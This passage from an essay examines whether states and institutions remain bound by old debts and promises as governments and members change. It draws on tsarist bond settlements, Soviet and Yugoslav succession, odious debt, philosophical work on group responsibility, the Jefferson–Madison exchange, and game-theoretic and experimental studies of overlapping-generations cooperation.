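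The Soviet side had a stronger argument in its claim for damages from Britain, whose troops had fought against the Bolsheviks in the Russian civil war. The claim, which Moscow put at about £2.05 billion in 1972, did not depend on who had inherited what. British ministers publicly dismissed it, but the Foreign Office's legal adviser had privately warned in 1924 that the later part of the intervention was probably illegal, and a private review by Eileen Denza in 1972 found no legal justification for any of the major incidents. Denza later helped negotiate the settlement, so the history she wrote with Poulsen is partly an insider's account.

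By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union wanted to sell bonds in London, but the Bank of England would not allow it while the old debts were outstanding. In the treaty of 15 July 1986 (UK Government, *Settlement of Mutual Financial and Property Claims arising before 1939*, 1986), each government agreed not to pursue its claims against the other. Britain released £2.65 million to the Soviet Union from old Russian official accounts. Denza had proposed that figure, which a colleague from the Bank of England said had "a certain spurious authenticity". Britain used the other tsarist assets in its banks to pay 3,677 claimants £62.4 million, which was 55 per cent of the face value of their bonds and property. Allowing for inflation since 1917, Denza and Poulsen estimate that the payment was about 2 per cent of what Russia had owed British investors.

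France settled with post-Soviet Russia in a memorandum of November 1996 and an agreement of May 1997. Russia promised $400 million in eight half-yearly payments, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 6824*, a written answer by the foreign ministry. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia, France Agree on Tsarist Debt Settlement* reported at the time that bondholders had claimed $30 billion. The deal cleared the way for Russia to join the Paris Club of creditor governments, where it could try to collect what other countries owed it.

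It is less clear whether Russia conceded that it had owed the money. Denza and Poulsen write that it admitted liability in 1996. But *Emprunts russes*, the report of the French commission that worked out how to share the payment (the Commission du suivi), describes Article 7 of the 1997 agreement as a general disclaimer of responsibility, while also saying that Russia had "in a way" accepted responsibility for the sovereign loans. The disclaimer seems the better guide to what Russia was willing to sign. Like the British waiver, it let the parties settle without agreeing on whether the debt had survived the revolution.

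Access to credit had more to do with both settlements than the rule of continuity, which did not make Moscow pay. But Moscow never won acceptance for the opposite rule, and did not apply it consistently to itself.

Private holders are still trying to collect. In June 2025 an American company, Noble Capital, sued Russia in Washington over dollar bonds that the imperial government had issued in December 1916, according to The Moscow Times' *US Investment Fund Sues Russia Over 225Bln in Unpaid Tsarist Era Debts* (2026). The company accuses Russia of breaching a "successor government doctrine". The phrase blurs the distinction between governments and states, since the state ordinarily remains the debtor and no government has to inherit the debt. Russia's lawyers replied that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had ever acknowledged responsibility for the bonds, according to IntelliNews' *Russia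 demands US fund withdraw $225.8bn Tsarist bond lawsuit*. Kancelaria Skarbiec reports that they also say the whole claim rests on one $1,000 bond that the company bought online for about $50.

A related company's suit against China over bonds from 1898 to 1913 failed in September 2025. The judge ruled that China was immune, so he did not have to decide whether the People's Republic owed the emperor's debts, as the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Does China Have to Pay Qing Dynasty Bonds?* explains. By September 2026 both cases were before the federal appeals court in Washington, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec. Immunity may keep American courts from ever deciding whether such debts survive a change of government.

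### Russia and Yugoslavia

After the tsar fell, his creditors could assume that Russia still existed. The break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia raised the harder question of whether any of the resulting states was the same state as the old one.

On 21 December 1991 eleven Soviet republics met in Alma-Ata, declared that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, and backed Russia's claim to the Soviet seat in the United Nations, including permanent membership of the Security Council. Three days later President Boris Yeltsin told the UN that Russia was continuing the Soviet membership. No member state objected, and Russia took the seat without applying for admission.

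Serbia and Montenegro made the same kind of claim in April 1992, when they formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia and declared that it continued the six-republic socialist federation. The other four republics rejected this, as did a commission of European judges under Robert Badinter, which found that the old federation had dissolved and that all the resulting states were new. In September 1992 the Security Council and the General Assembly decided that the Federal Republic could not automatically continue the old federation's UN membership and should apply for its own. It applied only after Slobodan Milošević lost power, and joined as a new member in November 2000.

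Size may explain part of the difference. Russia had about three-quarters of the Soviet Union's land and half its people, while Serbia and Montenegro had roughly two-fifths of Yugoslavia's land and slightly more of its people. But the gap in population share is probably too small to settle whether a state still exists. Both claimants also kept the old capital and much of the old administration, so each had a good case for what Collins calls descent.

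The consent of the other republics probably mattered more. Russia's neighbours and Western governments wanted a single state to take over the Soviet UN seat and nuclear weapons. Yugoslavia's former republics were at war with Belgrade or had recently been, and accepting its claim to be the same state would have strengthened its hold on the federation's embassies and foreign reserves. This fits Jansen's condition that others must accept a group's claim to be the same group as an earlier one. It also means a state's identity can depend partly on what its neighbours stand to gain or lose.

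The Federal Republic had failed to keep Yugoslavia's UN seat, but Serbia kept the seat of its union with Montenegro when Montenegro left in 2006, as the two republics had agreed in advance. Serbia also had more than nine-tenths of the union's people, so the case doesn't show that consent alone would have been enough.

The answer mattered less to creditors. In October 1991, before the Soviet Union dissolved, eight republics accepted joint liability for its foreign debt, so a lender could demand the full amount from any of them. A treaty in December divided the debt into shares and assigned Russia about 61 per cent. Russia later offered to take on the other republics' shares in return for their claims to Soviet property abroad, and it finished repaying the debt in 2017. The treaty covered only what the Soviet Union itself had borrowed, as Kancelaria Skarbiec notes, so it left out the tsar's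 bonds.

Yugoslavia's lenders kept their claims after the country broke up. In December 1992 the International Monetary Fund divided what the federation owed it among the five new states. Belgrade was assigned the largest share, about 36.5 per cent, even though its claim to be the same state as the old federation had failed.

### Odious debt

Alexander Sack, a former official of the tsar's finance ministry, set out the best-known exception to the rule of continuity in a 1927 treatise. He argued that a debt is *odious*, and does not bind the state after the regime falls, if the government borrowed without the population's consent, the money did not serve the population's interests, and the lender knew or should have known both facts.

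No court has adopted this doctrine as a rule of law, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec. One reason is that the conditions are hard to prove. Money from a loan mixes with taxes in the treasury, so a dictator who borrows for a hospital may be freeing other money for the secret police. Bonds also change hands, and the present owner may not know what the first lender knew. Many disputes never reach a ruling on the debt itself, because governments negotiate a settlement or claim immunity.

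Taft came close to the doctrine of odious debt without using it. The Royal Bank lost because the money served no public purpose and the bank knew it, which roughly matches Sack's second and third conditions. Taft did not require the first, that the people had not consented. He thought they had accepted Tinoco's government, so a loan from the same bank to build roads might well have bound Costa Rica.

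Sack condemned the Bolshevik default as the act of a lawless government, as Denza and Poulsen note, although the Bolsheviks' talk of chains sounds like his doctrine of odious debt. Soviet negotiators did not try to separate the odious loans from the others. They demanded details of each claim in the 1930s because they knew that few claimants still had the papers. The 1916 bonds would have been hard to classify anyway, because the tsar ruled without democratic consent but the money helped pay for a war against an invading army.

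Sack's exception would be pointless if all debts lapsed with the regime that took them on. It rests on the idea that ordinary debts survive because the state borrowed through its government for its own purposes, whereas an odious loan was never the state's in that sense. Like Taft's objection, it concerns whether the debt can be attributed to the state, without disputing that the state is still the same one. The disagreement is over how bad a government must be before it stops acting for its state. Fleming sets a low standard for acting on a state's behalf, and would hold a state to many loans that Sack's first condition puts in doubt.

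### Changed circumstances

A state may also argue that circumstances have changed too much for an old agreement to bind it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the remaining obligations. A state can't use this argument to escape a boundary treaty, or when its own breach caused the change.

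The International Court of Justice applied these conditions strictly in 1997. Communist Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and declared the treaty at an end in 1992, citing the fall of communism, the project's poor economic prospects and new knowledge about environmental damage. The court held that these changes, even taken together, did not transform the obligations radically enough to end the treaty. The treaty was meant to produce electricity, control floods and improve navigation, and none of these aims depended on communism.

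Czechoslovakia had split in the meantime, and Hungary argued that its treaty partner no longer existed. The court held that the treaty created rights and duties attached to a stretch of river, and that these had passed to Slovakia. The treaty therefore remained in force after both governments that signed it, and one of the two states, had ceased to exist.

Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a new government doesn't count as a fundamental change of circumstances merely because it disagrees with the old one. The article covers only circumstances that both parties relied on when they consented, and these don't include one party's later preferences. It would also have given the Soviet delegation of April 1922 little help, because poverty makes a debt harder to pay without changing the sum owed, and because the article governs treaties between states, not bonds held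 by private savers.

### Withdrawal

A government that wants to leave a treaty can often do so without denying that its predecessor bound the state. Many treaties contain an exit clause. If a treaty has none, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if all the parties agree, if they intended to permit it, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In the last two cases, the state must give at least a year's notice.

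The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines requires six months' notice to withdraw. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had joined in the early 2000s, gave notice in June 2025 and left that December. Ukraine could not do the same, because a withdrawal doesn't take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. Several other parties objected that the treaty doesn't allow suspension.

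The Baltic states had to wait six months to withdraw because the other parties had a right to notice. If obligations rested only on the present government's will, the states would have had no reason to wait. They could withdraw because the other parties had accepted in advance that any member might leave, whereas the port authority's promise to the fishing village had no clause allowing withdrawal.

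Withdrawing from a treaty also doesn't cancel what a state already owes under it. Under the Vienna Convention, the end of a treaty frees the parties from carrying it out further but doesn't affect rights and obligations that arose while it was in force, unless they agree otherwise. When Britain left the European Union in 2020, it agreed to keep paying its share of spending that the union had committed to while Britain was a member.

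## Who is responsible, and why newcomers should pay

Some of the taxpayers who funded Britain's payments to the European Union after 2020 were too young to vote when the EU committed to the spending. An institution can pay only with money it gets from people, and eventually none of those people will have had any part in the promise. A newcomer can reasonably ask why she should pay. Her complaint is stronger if only individuals can be responsible for anything, because then only the people who made the promise are responsible for it, even after they leave.

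### When a group can answer for what it does

In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that its operator, Townsend Thoresen, had very poor safety standards. Yet List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility* that the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. The company's trial for manslaughter collapsed in 1990 because English law then required prosecutors to show that some senior individual was guilty.

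Pettit discusses the ferry in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007), where he argues that a company can itself be fit to be held responsible. He sets three conditions:

- *Value relevance*: the agent faces a choice between options that differ in being good or bad, right or wrong.
- *Value judgement*: the agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge those options.
- *Value sensitivity*: the agent has enough control to choose between the options on the basis of that judgement.

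A ferry company can meet the first two fairly easily. It chooses whether to sail without checking the doors, and its board can put safety on the agenda and vote on it. Control is harder to establish, because a company acts only through people. If a particular sailor leaves the doors open, the company itself may seem to have controlled nothing.

Pettit compares a company to water boiling in a sealed flask. When the glass cracks, one molecule triggers the crack, but the boiling made it practically certain that some molecule would. A company can similarly arrange its rules and routines so that somebody shuts the doors, whoever has the job that day. If Pettit is right, a company can also control what its future members will do.

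Pettit also argues that we need group responsibility because some harms would otherwise have nobody to answer for them. His voting cases show how this can happen. Suppose three co-owners of a company are deciding whether to run a machine without a guard. They agree that this is acceptable if and only if the voltage is low, visitors can't reach the machine, and its cut-off switch works.

| | Low voltage? | Visitors kept out? | Switch works? | Run it without a guard? |
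|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Owner 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Owner 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Company, reasoning from the majorities | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The company runs the machine, which electrocutes a delivery driver. All three owners thought running it was wrong, and all three voted honestly. If they also had reasonable grounds for their votes, none of them deserves much blame. The company acted on a false judgement that it could have checked, so Pettit would hold the company responsible. He warns that otherwise people could organise themselves to do harm that none of them would have to answer for.

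List points out that a shortfall doesn't prove that a group is responsible. In a freak stampede, pedestrians may injure one another although neither they nor the police did anything wrong, and then nobody is responsible. Unlike the crowd, the company can make judgements and act on them, so the case for holding it responsible has to rest on the three conditions rather than on the shortfall.

In *Against Corporate Responsibility*, Moen (2024) denies that there is any shortfall. Members who can vote tactically control what their group believes, so they are responsible for what it does. Any one of the three owners could have stopped the machine by voting against one more premise. Blaming people for not lying seems harsh, but the owners could also have looked at the result and objected.

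This is a good answer when the same people cast all the votes. But if different owners had settled the three questions years apart, as the port authority's successive boards did, the last owners to vote might have had good reason to trust the earlier findings. Turnover therefore makes shortfalls more likely.

### The case against blaming groups

The Welsh philosopher H. D. Lewis thought that only individuals could be guilty. In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), written when the question of German war guilt was still fresh, he called the idea of group responsibility "barbarous". He argued that if people literally shared guilt, everyone in a group would be equally good or bad, whatever each had done.

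Lewis thought we speak of shared guilt only because we describe events loosely. A burglary may involve a hardened criminal, a reluctant novice, an acquaintance who supplied information and a dealer who sold the goods. Each is guilty in proportion to his own part, so there are really several crimes. When a poor woman steals a loaf for her children, particular people may be to blame for leaving her in need, but only to the extent that each could have helped, and "society" isn't her accomplice. Lewis applied the same reasoning to Germany, asking what one could have expected of the average citizen under a ruthless government.

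Most of this is an objection to spreading a group's guilt among its members, which Pettit does not propose. In the machine case, he blames the company because the owners are not to blame. But Lewis also denied that a social structure could bear responsibility. Cooper's *Collective Responsibility* (1968) replied that a statement about a group often can't be translated into statements about named people. A schoolmaster who says that the Third Form gave him grey hair may just mean Johnny, Mike and Charlie, but a tennis club remains the same club when new members join, so blaming the club can't be the same as blaming its current members.

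In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) argues that the case for a separate corporate agent rests on a mistake related to the fallacy of division, which is assuming that whatever is true of a whole must be true of each part. Forty rowers may together weigh three tonnes although none of them does, but the crew isn't an additional object with its own weight. Similarly, a company may do something that no member does without being anything more than its members. Velasquez adds that individuals always cause what a company does, and that its intentions are only "as-if" intentions, like those we ascribe to a thermostat.

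The point about division is sound, but it doesn't refute Pettit's view that a group made up only of people can meet the conditions for agency. The comparison with a thermostat is also poor, because a company can consider a moral objection, vote on it and change its conduct.

In *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit*, the legal philosopher John Hasnas argues that we should not hold companies responsible, even if they can be responsible. He argues that doing so achieves nothing useful that we can't achieve in other ways and is incompatible with the values of a liberal society. In an earlier article, Hasnas (2012) concluded that corporate moral responsibility is acceptable only when it has no practical significance.

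Punishment shows the worry about liberal values most clearly. A fine on the ferry company would have taken money from shareholders, and perhaps staff, who had nothing to do with the doors. The longer a prosecution takes, the more of them will have joined after the accident. Lewis observed that punishing an individual also hurts innocent people. John Locke had proposed executing those who fought an unjust war but sparing their property, for the sake of their wives and children. Lewis replied that a family might suffer more from losing a father than from losing his land. But nobody treats the family as guilty, and those who fine a company should be as careful not to treat its employees as guilty.

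Pettit's best reply to Hasnas is that blame gives members a reason to reform their group. A victim may also want an acknowledgement of wrongdoing, which an insurance payment can't provide. These benefits probably don't justify criminal fines, since regulators can demand better procedures and courts can award compensation without deciding that a company is guilty. But Hasnas's argument doesn't apply to debts, since a lender can demand repayment without blaming anyone.

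### Groups whose values came from outsiders

Founders, owners and courts often impose a group's values and procedures, so a group may meet Pettit's conditions without having chosen either. Philosophers called *historicists* hold that an agent's past can cancel its responsibility. In one standard example, a dean who wants a philosopher called Beth to work harder hires brainwashers, who replace her values with those of an industrious colleague. Historicists say that Beth isn't responsible for any wrong she then does.

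Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, ask whether an organisation could use the same excuse. They describe four cases.

| Case | What outsiders imposed | What the organisation then did |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | An administrator makes a safety-minded firm's production committee vote only on premises | Cut engineers' hours, delayed maintenance and raised output, after which workers died |
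| Disaster | Founders give a mining company three departments that communicate too slowly | Cut costs in every department, which together caused a dam to collapse |
| Minerals | Founders create a phone company that can't make a profit without some conflict minerals | Bought the minerals and so helped to fund violence |
| Labor | Owners of an ethical clothing company sell its shares to the public, which creates a duty to maximise profit | Used sweatshops |

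Collins and de Haan think all four organisations are responsible. Three leading historicist theories imply that the organisations in Safety and Labor are not, and one of these theories implies the same about the other two organisations. Collins and de Haan therefore propose two new tests.

Their *Guarding Principle* excuses an agent for an action directly caused by manipulation if the agent did everything one could reasonably expect to avoid being manipulated. Beth had no reason to expect brainwashers. But an organisation consists of other agents, so it should expect people to interfere with it. The clothing company could have guarded against this by writing ethical production into its constitution before the sale.

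Their *Manipulation Principle* excuses an agent if the manipulation both bypassed its deliberation and determined how it acted. The clothing company still decided which factories to use and how much to pay them after it had its new duty to shareholders. An organisation is more responsible the more discretion it keeps.

The principles work well for the clothing company, especially as real company law seldom requires directors to maximise profit so strictly. They are harder to apply to organisations that were badly designed from the start, since a company can't guard against anything before it exists. Collins and de Haan have to say that the design did not directly cause the harm, because the company's own decisions came in between. This is plausible for the mining departments, which could have avoided the collapse within their budgets. It is less plausible for the phone company, which could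 choose where to buy conflict minerals but could not avoid them altogether and stay in business.

*Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility* (Piovarchy 2023) would treat the phone company differently. Piovarchy imagines a firm, ACME, whose constitution prevents it from considering harm to the environment. ACME poisons a village's water and can't do otherwise. On Pettit's conditions, it seems to have an excuse, because it lacks the necessary judgement or control. Yet most people would probably blame it even more. Piovarchy argues that a group deserves blame when its conduct expresses an objectionable view of what counts as a reason, even if it couldn't have formed a better one.

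The villagers can blame ACME itself, not only the founders who set up its procedures. Every long-lived institution got its original procedures from people who are no longer there, and if that were an excuse, old institutions could hardly ever be responsible for anything.

This kind of excuse would not release a company from a promise. If the clothing company had guaranteed its workers fair wages before the sale, the workers could still demand them.

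### Blame, payment and promises

Suppose the port authority that promised in 1990 to dredge the fishing village's harbour raises money through a levy on its town's households. In 2020 it needs £40 from each household to keep the promise, and it bills a nurse who moved to the town in 2019.

*Blame* is a judgement that someone has done wrong, and the nurse has done nothing wrong. *Liability to pay* means that others may require money from her, whether or not she is at fault. The *duty to keep the promise* belongs to the port authority, and its board members have to carry it out. If the nurse won a seat on the board in 2020, she would have a duty to vote for the dredging, but she still wouldn't be to blame for the silt.

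Lewis accepted part of this distinction. He thought a prime minister could accept the consequences of a colleague's mistake but could not take on the moral blame for it. He even allowed that a defeated aggressor might have to pay reparations, although the cost would fall on babies not yet born.

But liability without fault can be unjust. The philosopher Joel Feinberg counted it as one of four kinds of collective responsibility, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives an example from the United States Navy. When several sailors misbehave in port, the whole crew may lose its shore leave, which damages morale and usually fails to improve discipline. The nurse's levy is meant to give the village what it is owed, so if a charity paid for the dredging, nobody would need to bill her. A charity could not take the sailors' punishment for them, because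 punishment is meant to fall on particular people.

Holly Lawford-Smith goes further in *Not in Their Name* (2019). She argues that ordinary citizens don't share their state's guilt because the state, as an agent, consists of the people who run it, such as ministers, legislators and officials. On this view, the nurse isn't a member of the port authority, just as a passenger isn't a member of a railway company.

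That protects her from blame, but it makes the bill harder to justify, because the authority can't simply tell her that her own group owes the money. Still, people can owe taxes to a state without being members of it. Foreign residents pay taxes that service the national debt, and nobody thinks they are therefore to blame for how the state spent the loans. The levy needs a justification that doesn't depend on guilt, and perhaps not on membership either.

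### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought that newcomers should not have to pay. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter he wrote from Paris on 6 September 1789, he argued from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and take its produce without using it up. The historian Herbert Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, writes that the idea was commonplace at the time, but that Jefferson drew unusually precise conclusions from it.

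Jefferson argued that when a man dies, his land returns to society. Society's laws may give it to his children on condition that they pay his debts, but he has no natural right to burden the land himself. If he did, he could use up the land's income for several generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead. Jefferson thought the same was true of a whole generation, because the rights of a group are only the sum of its members' rights. No higher authority can make one generation pay another's debts, so generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

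It follows that a generation may borrow only what it can repay in its own time. To work out how long that was, Jefferson used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and live to the ages in the table. It would always contain 617,703 people, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Since a majority binds a society, he concluded that no debt could be valid for longer than 19 years.

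Jefferson illustrated the rule by imagining that Louis XV and his contemporaries had borrowed money from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", paying no interest for nineteen years and 12⅝ per cent a year for ever after. That rate is roughly what a 5 per cent loan would require if the unpaid interest compounded. After nineteen years the debt would be 1.05¹⁹, or about 2.53, times the original sum, and 5 per cent of that is about 12.6 per cent of the original loan. The borrowers would have enjoyed the money and left all the interest to people who had no say in the loan, and Jefferson thought those people would owe nothing.

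The example is persuasive because the loan bought only pleasure. The rule gives a stranger result for the Lekdijk bond, which would have lapsed in 1667. At 50 guilders a year, its holders would have received 950 guilders for the 1,000 that de Meijer lent. A lender who knew the rule would have asked for about 83 guilders a year, to recover the loan and still earn 5 per cent before the bond lapsed. The landowners of the first nineteen years would then have paid for all the work on the piers, and their successors would have been protected for free.

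Jefferson's calculation also doesn't protect newcomers as well as he thought. His society always has the same number of adults, so when half of the original adults have died, half of the living ones must have come of age since the loan. Just before the debt expires, about 174,000 people who never agreed to it are helping to pay. Someone who turns 21 the day after the loan is signed could pay for almost the full nineteen years. If it is fair to bind these people, Jefferson must explain why it becomes unfair once they are the majority.

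One could also answer Jefferson that the nation itself borrowed the money and still owes it, but the living would have to repay it.

His practical proposal was more moderate. France could easily afford the interest on its actual debt, so he treated paying it as a matter of honour or expediency. He wanted the new French constitution to declare that future loans would be void after nineteen years, which would make lenders and borrowers more cautious and wars harder to finance. Lenders who had accepted that limit in advance could hardly complain when the debt lapsed.

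### Madison's reply

Madison answered in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* on 4 February 1790. He accepted that nature gives the earth to the living, but only in its natural state. The dead had improved it, and those who benefit from the improvements should take on the obligations that come with them. Some debts serve later generations more than the one that borrows. A war loan may prevent a conquest whose effects would last for centuries, and Madison thought that the United States perhaps incurred its own debt mainly for posterity. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such loans.

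Madison's own limit was that the living should not have to pay more than the value of what the dead had passed on to them. He added that few of the burdens on nations would pass even this test. The French king's party would fail it completely, while the Lekdijk piers would probably pass.

By this standard, the nurse should pay her £40 if the breakwater is worth at least that much to her, perhaps because it protects her street from storms. But benefit can't explain the village's claim. Boats from another town may shelter behind the same breakwater, and their owners owe the village nothing. And if a storm had destroyed the breakwater in 2018 but left the silt, the port authority would still owe the promised dredging, even though the nurse would have received no benefit. Madison's principle is more useful for dividing a cost fairly than for deciding who must pay it.

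Madison also argued that newcomers give *tacit assent*, which we may infer when they don't object. Jefferson relied on majority rule, but Madison pointed out that a majority has no natural right to bind a minority, so people have to agree to majority rule. If newcomers could not agree to it tacitly, society would need everyone's express consent to its laws whenever someone came of age. Jefferson's calculation has a gap here, because his rule also binds people who never voted for the loan.

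It is less clear that silence amounts to assent. David Hume objected in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language can't freely choose to leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea. The nurse chose to move to the town and could have asked about its debts, but her neighbour, who was born there, gets the same bill without having made that choice.

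Madison's practical objections were mainly to Jefferson's further idea that all laws should expire after nineteen years. He argued that property rights depend on laws, so their value would fall as each deadline approached, and that people would fight over what should replace the expiring laws. Yet Madison said he would have liked to see Congress announce Jefferson's principle, as a check on a generation tempted to burden its successors unfairly.

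### Modern reasons for sharing the cost

In *Collective Responsibility and the State* (2011), Anna Stilz argues that citizens have reason to authorise a democratic state that protects their basic rights, even if they never agreed to it. She concludes that they can owe a share of the cost of putting right the state's wrongs without sharing the blame for them. The subjects of a tyranny have no such reason, so they don't owe a share.

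Stilz's argument treats the nurse and her locally born neighbour alike, unlike the appeal to tacit assent. But a reason to authorise an institution now isn't obviously a reason to accept what it did in 1990. Under Britain's Partnership Act of 1890, someone who joins a firm doesn't thereby become liable to its creditors for anything done before she joined. Stilz's argument covers old promises only if the institution the nurse has reason to authorise comes with its existing debts. That is plausible for a port authority or a state, because neither could function for long if each new arrival were exempt from its earlier debts.

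Fleming's "authorisation by fiction" deals more directly with people who could not have authorised anything at the time. It develops Hobbes's idea that a representative can act for someone who is unable to appoint one, as a guardian acts for a child. Hobbes added that the child becomes the author of the guardian's actions only after growing up and judging them reasonable. Under the same condition, the nurse is bound by a promise that a fair-minded person in her place would accept, such as an undertaking to repair damage from a useful breakwater, but not by one that merely enriched the board of 1990. The analogy is imperfect because a guardian has only one child to think about, whereas the board also had its own voters, whom it could please by leaving others to pay.

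In *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021), Avia Pasternak argues that citizens who currently take part in their state intentionally, by obeying its laws, paying its taxes and supporting its institutions, can fairly share its burdens. They may have to bear equal shares even if some did much more than others. Their participation has to be genuine, so a dissident who goes along with a dictatorship only because she has no alternative may be exempt.

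Pasternak's theory works well for a citizen who votes, uses public services and thinks of the state as hers. It is less helpful to a tax office, which can't easily tell a genuine participant from a resentful one. Like Stilz's theory, it also needs an extra step to cover past decisions. The nurse takes part in the town's affairs today, but she couldn't have taken part in a vote held almost thirty years before she arrived. The extra step would be to show that keeping the town's old promises is part of what its people are now doing together.

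Janna Thompson gives a reason for that step in *Taking Responsibility for the Past* (2002). People sign treaties, take out long loans and make other promises that they expect their successors to keep. They can't consistently hold their successors to these promises while refusing to keep similar ones that they inherited. If the port authority takes out a thirty-year loan in 2020 to build a new quay, it asks the lender to trust that the boards of the 2040s will repay it. It can't then tell the village that a board isn't bound by what an earlier board promised.

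Jefferson could accept the argument and still refuse to pay, as long as he stopped making long-term promises himself. A generation that did so would be consistent, but it would have to manage without thirty-year loans and lasting treaties. Its refusal would also come too late for the village, which relied on the 1990 promise before anyone announced the change. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest against people who want their own promises kept after they are gone but won't keep the ones they inherited. It doesn't require them to honour odious debts, because they could not reasonably expect their successors to repay such loans.

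The nurse pays less each year because the authority can spread the cost of its quay over three decades, which it can do only because lenders expect later boards to pay. She benefits from this whether or not she wants to bind anybody in the 2040s, and that benefit gives her a reason to contribute to the dredging even if the old breakwater does nothing for her. If she moves away in 2021, she will owe no further levies, and the authority will have to raise the rest of the money from whoever lives there then.

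## Why institutions keep commitments in practice when their members change

The port authority may owe the village its dredging, and the nurse may have good reason to pay her £40, but the board can still vote to spend the money on a car park. A board member who supports the levy hears complaints about it this year, while the main reward, the continued trust of banks and neighbours, comes largely after she has left. If nothing offset this, institutions would break many more old promises than they do.

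Economists, sociologists and political scientists have proposed several mechanisms that might offset the effect of turnover on an institution's commitments. Some work only if members leave a few at a time, while others would still work if everyone left on the same day.

### Members who overlap

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with limited careers will cooperate more in an organisation with no fixed end than we would expect from a one-off encounter. They do so because their careers overlap, so most of them still have something to lose.

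Suppose a harbour trust has four trustees and makes yearly payments on an old loan. Each trustee serves four terms, and one is replaced at the end of each term. In each term, a trustee can help raise the money or leave it to the others. A trustee who helps loses 5 in time and popularity, but each of the four, including the helper, gains 2, because a trust that pays its debts can borrow for projects they all want. The helper is therefore 3 worse off overall, even though the total gain of 8 to the four trustees exceeds the helper's loss of 5.

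Trustees who thought only about the current term would never contribute. But the trustees might follow a rule that everyone contributes except the longest-serving trustee, and that if anyone else fails to contribute, nobody ever contributes again. Three trustees then contribute in each term, and every trustee receives 6.

| Term served | Receives | Contributes | Net | Gain from shirking now | Later benefits lost by shirking |
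|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 |
| Second | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0 | 6 | exempt | none |

A trustee who shirks in her third term saves 5 but loses the 2 her own effort would have brought her, a net gain of 3. But the others then contribute nothing in her fourth term, so she gets 0 instead of 6. She therefore does better by contributing, and ends up with 9 over her four terms, compared with 0 if nobody ever contributed.

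The table gives later terms the same weight as the present one. If trustees value later terms less, the newcomer is the first to stop contributing, because her reward is three terms away. A trustee who valued each term at 60 per cent of the one before it would still contribute in her third term but not in her first. With these numbers, the rule holds only if trustees value each term at no less than about 68 per cent of the one before it.

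Now suppose that all four trustees arrive and leave together. In the fourth term nobody has anything to lose, so nobody contributes. In the third term they know that the fourth will bring nothing whatever they do, so they don't contribute then either, and the same reasoning applies to the first two terms. Each ends up with 0 but would have had 12 if all four had contributed throughout. The same thing happens in a trust with staggered departures if everybody knows when it will close.

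Cremer applied the theory to careers and showed that giving the youngest workers the hardest tasks can be best. Dickson and Shepsle reached a related result. *Working and Shirking* compares norms that excuse only senior members with norms under which both the young and the old depend on those in between. If people don't discount the future, then for every norm of the second kind there is one that excuses only senior members and that everyone would prefer at the start of their career. In the harbour trust, excusing the newcomer as well would leave two trustees contributing each term and cut each trustee's total from 9 to 6.

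An exit prize could give even the senior trustee a reason to work. *Can exit prizes induce lame ducks to shirk less?* (Helland, Hovi and Monkerud 2012) discusses such prizes, which an organisation pays to departing members who served well to the end. To work in her fourth term, the trustee would need a prize of more than 3. The other three gain 6 between them from her effort, so they could afford it. But if they pay her after she has gone, the prize depends on the remaining trustees keeping an old promise.

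Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved much more generally that members who stay and overlap for long enough can sustain almost any outcome that benefits them all. This generality is also a weakness, because the outcome need not benefit anyone else. Four trustees could use the same kind of rule to keep a fraud secret, with each generation staying quiet until its turn to profit. Overlap helps the trust's lender only because the trustees want to borrow again. The trustees could also settle into never contributing, since nobody gains by being the only one to contribute.

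### Overlap in the laboratory

The theory assumes that people look ahead and punish one another as the rule requires. In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998) asked people to play a simple game of this kind and to write out complete strategies for it. The players failed to take advantage of the overlap between generations. This is the main finding of the published version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), and the failure persisted even when the experimenters recommended a strategy that would have supported cooperation.

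*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) tested Cremer's idea more directly. It compared two kinds of two-person organisations: those with staggered replacement, where one member left each period, and those where both members were replaced at once. Staggered replacement made little difference, and the results gave the theory "at best weak support". New members who joined an existing partner responded to the organisation's history, as the theory predicts, but not strongly enough to raise cooperation by much.

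In experiments where people can pay into a common fund, contributions usually fall over successive rounds. *Birth, death and public good provision* (Duffy and Lafky, 2015) found that average contributions fell significantly less in groups that periodically replaced old members with new ones than in groups with fixed membership. But only the fixed groups had a shared final round, so the groups differed in more than turnover. Contributions may have fallen less because there was no shared final round, or because newcomers arrived before anyone had disappointed them.

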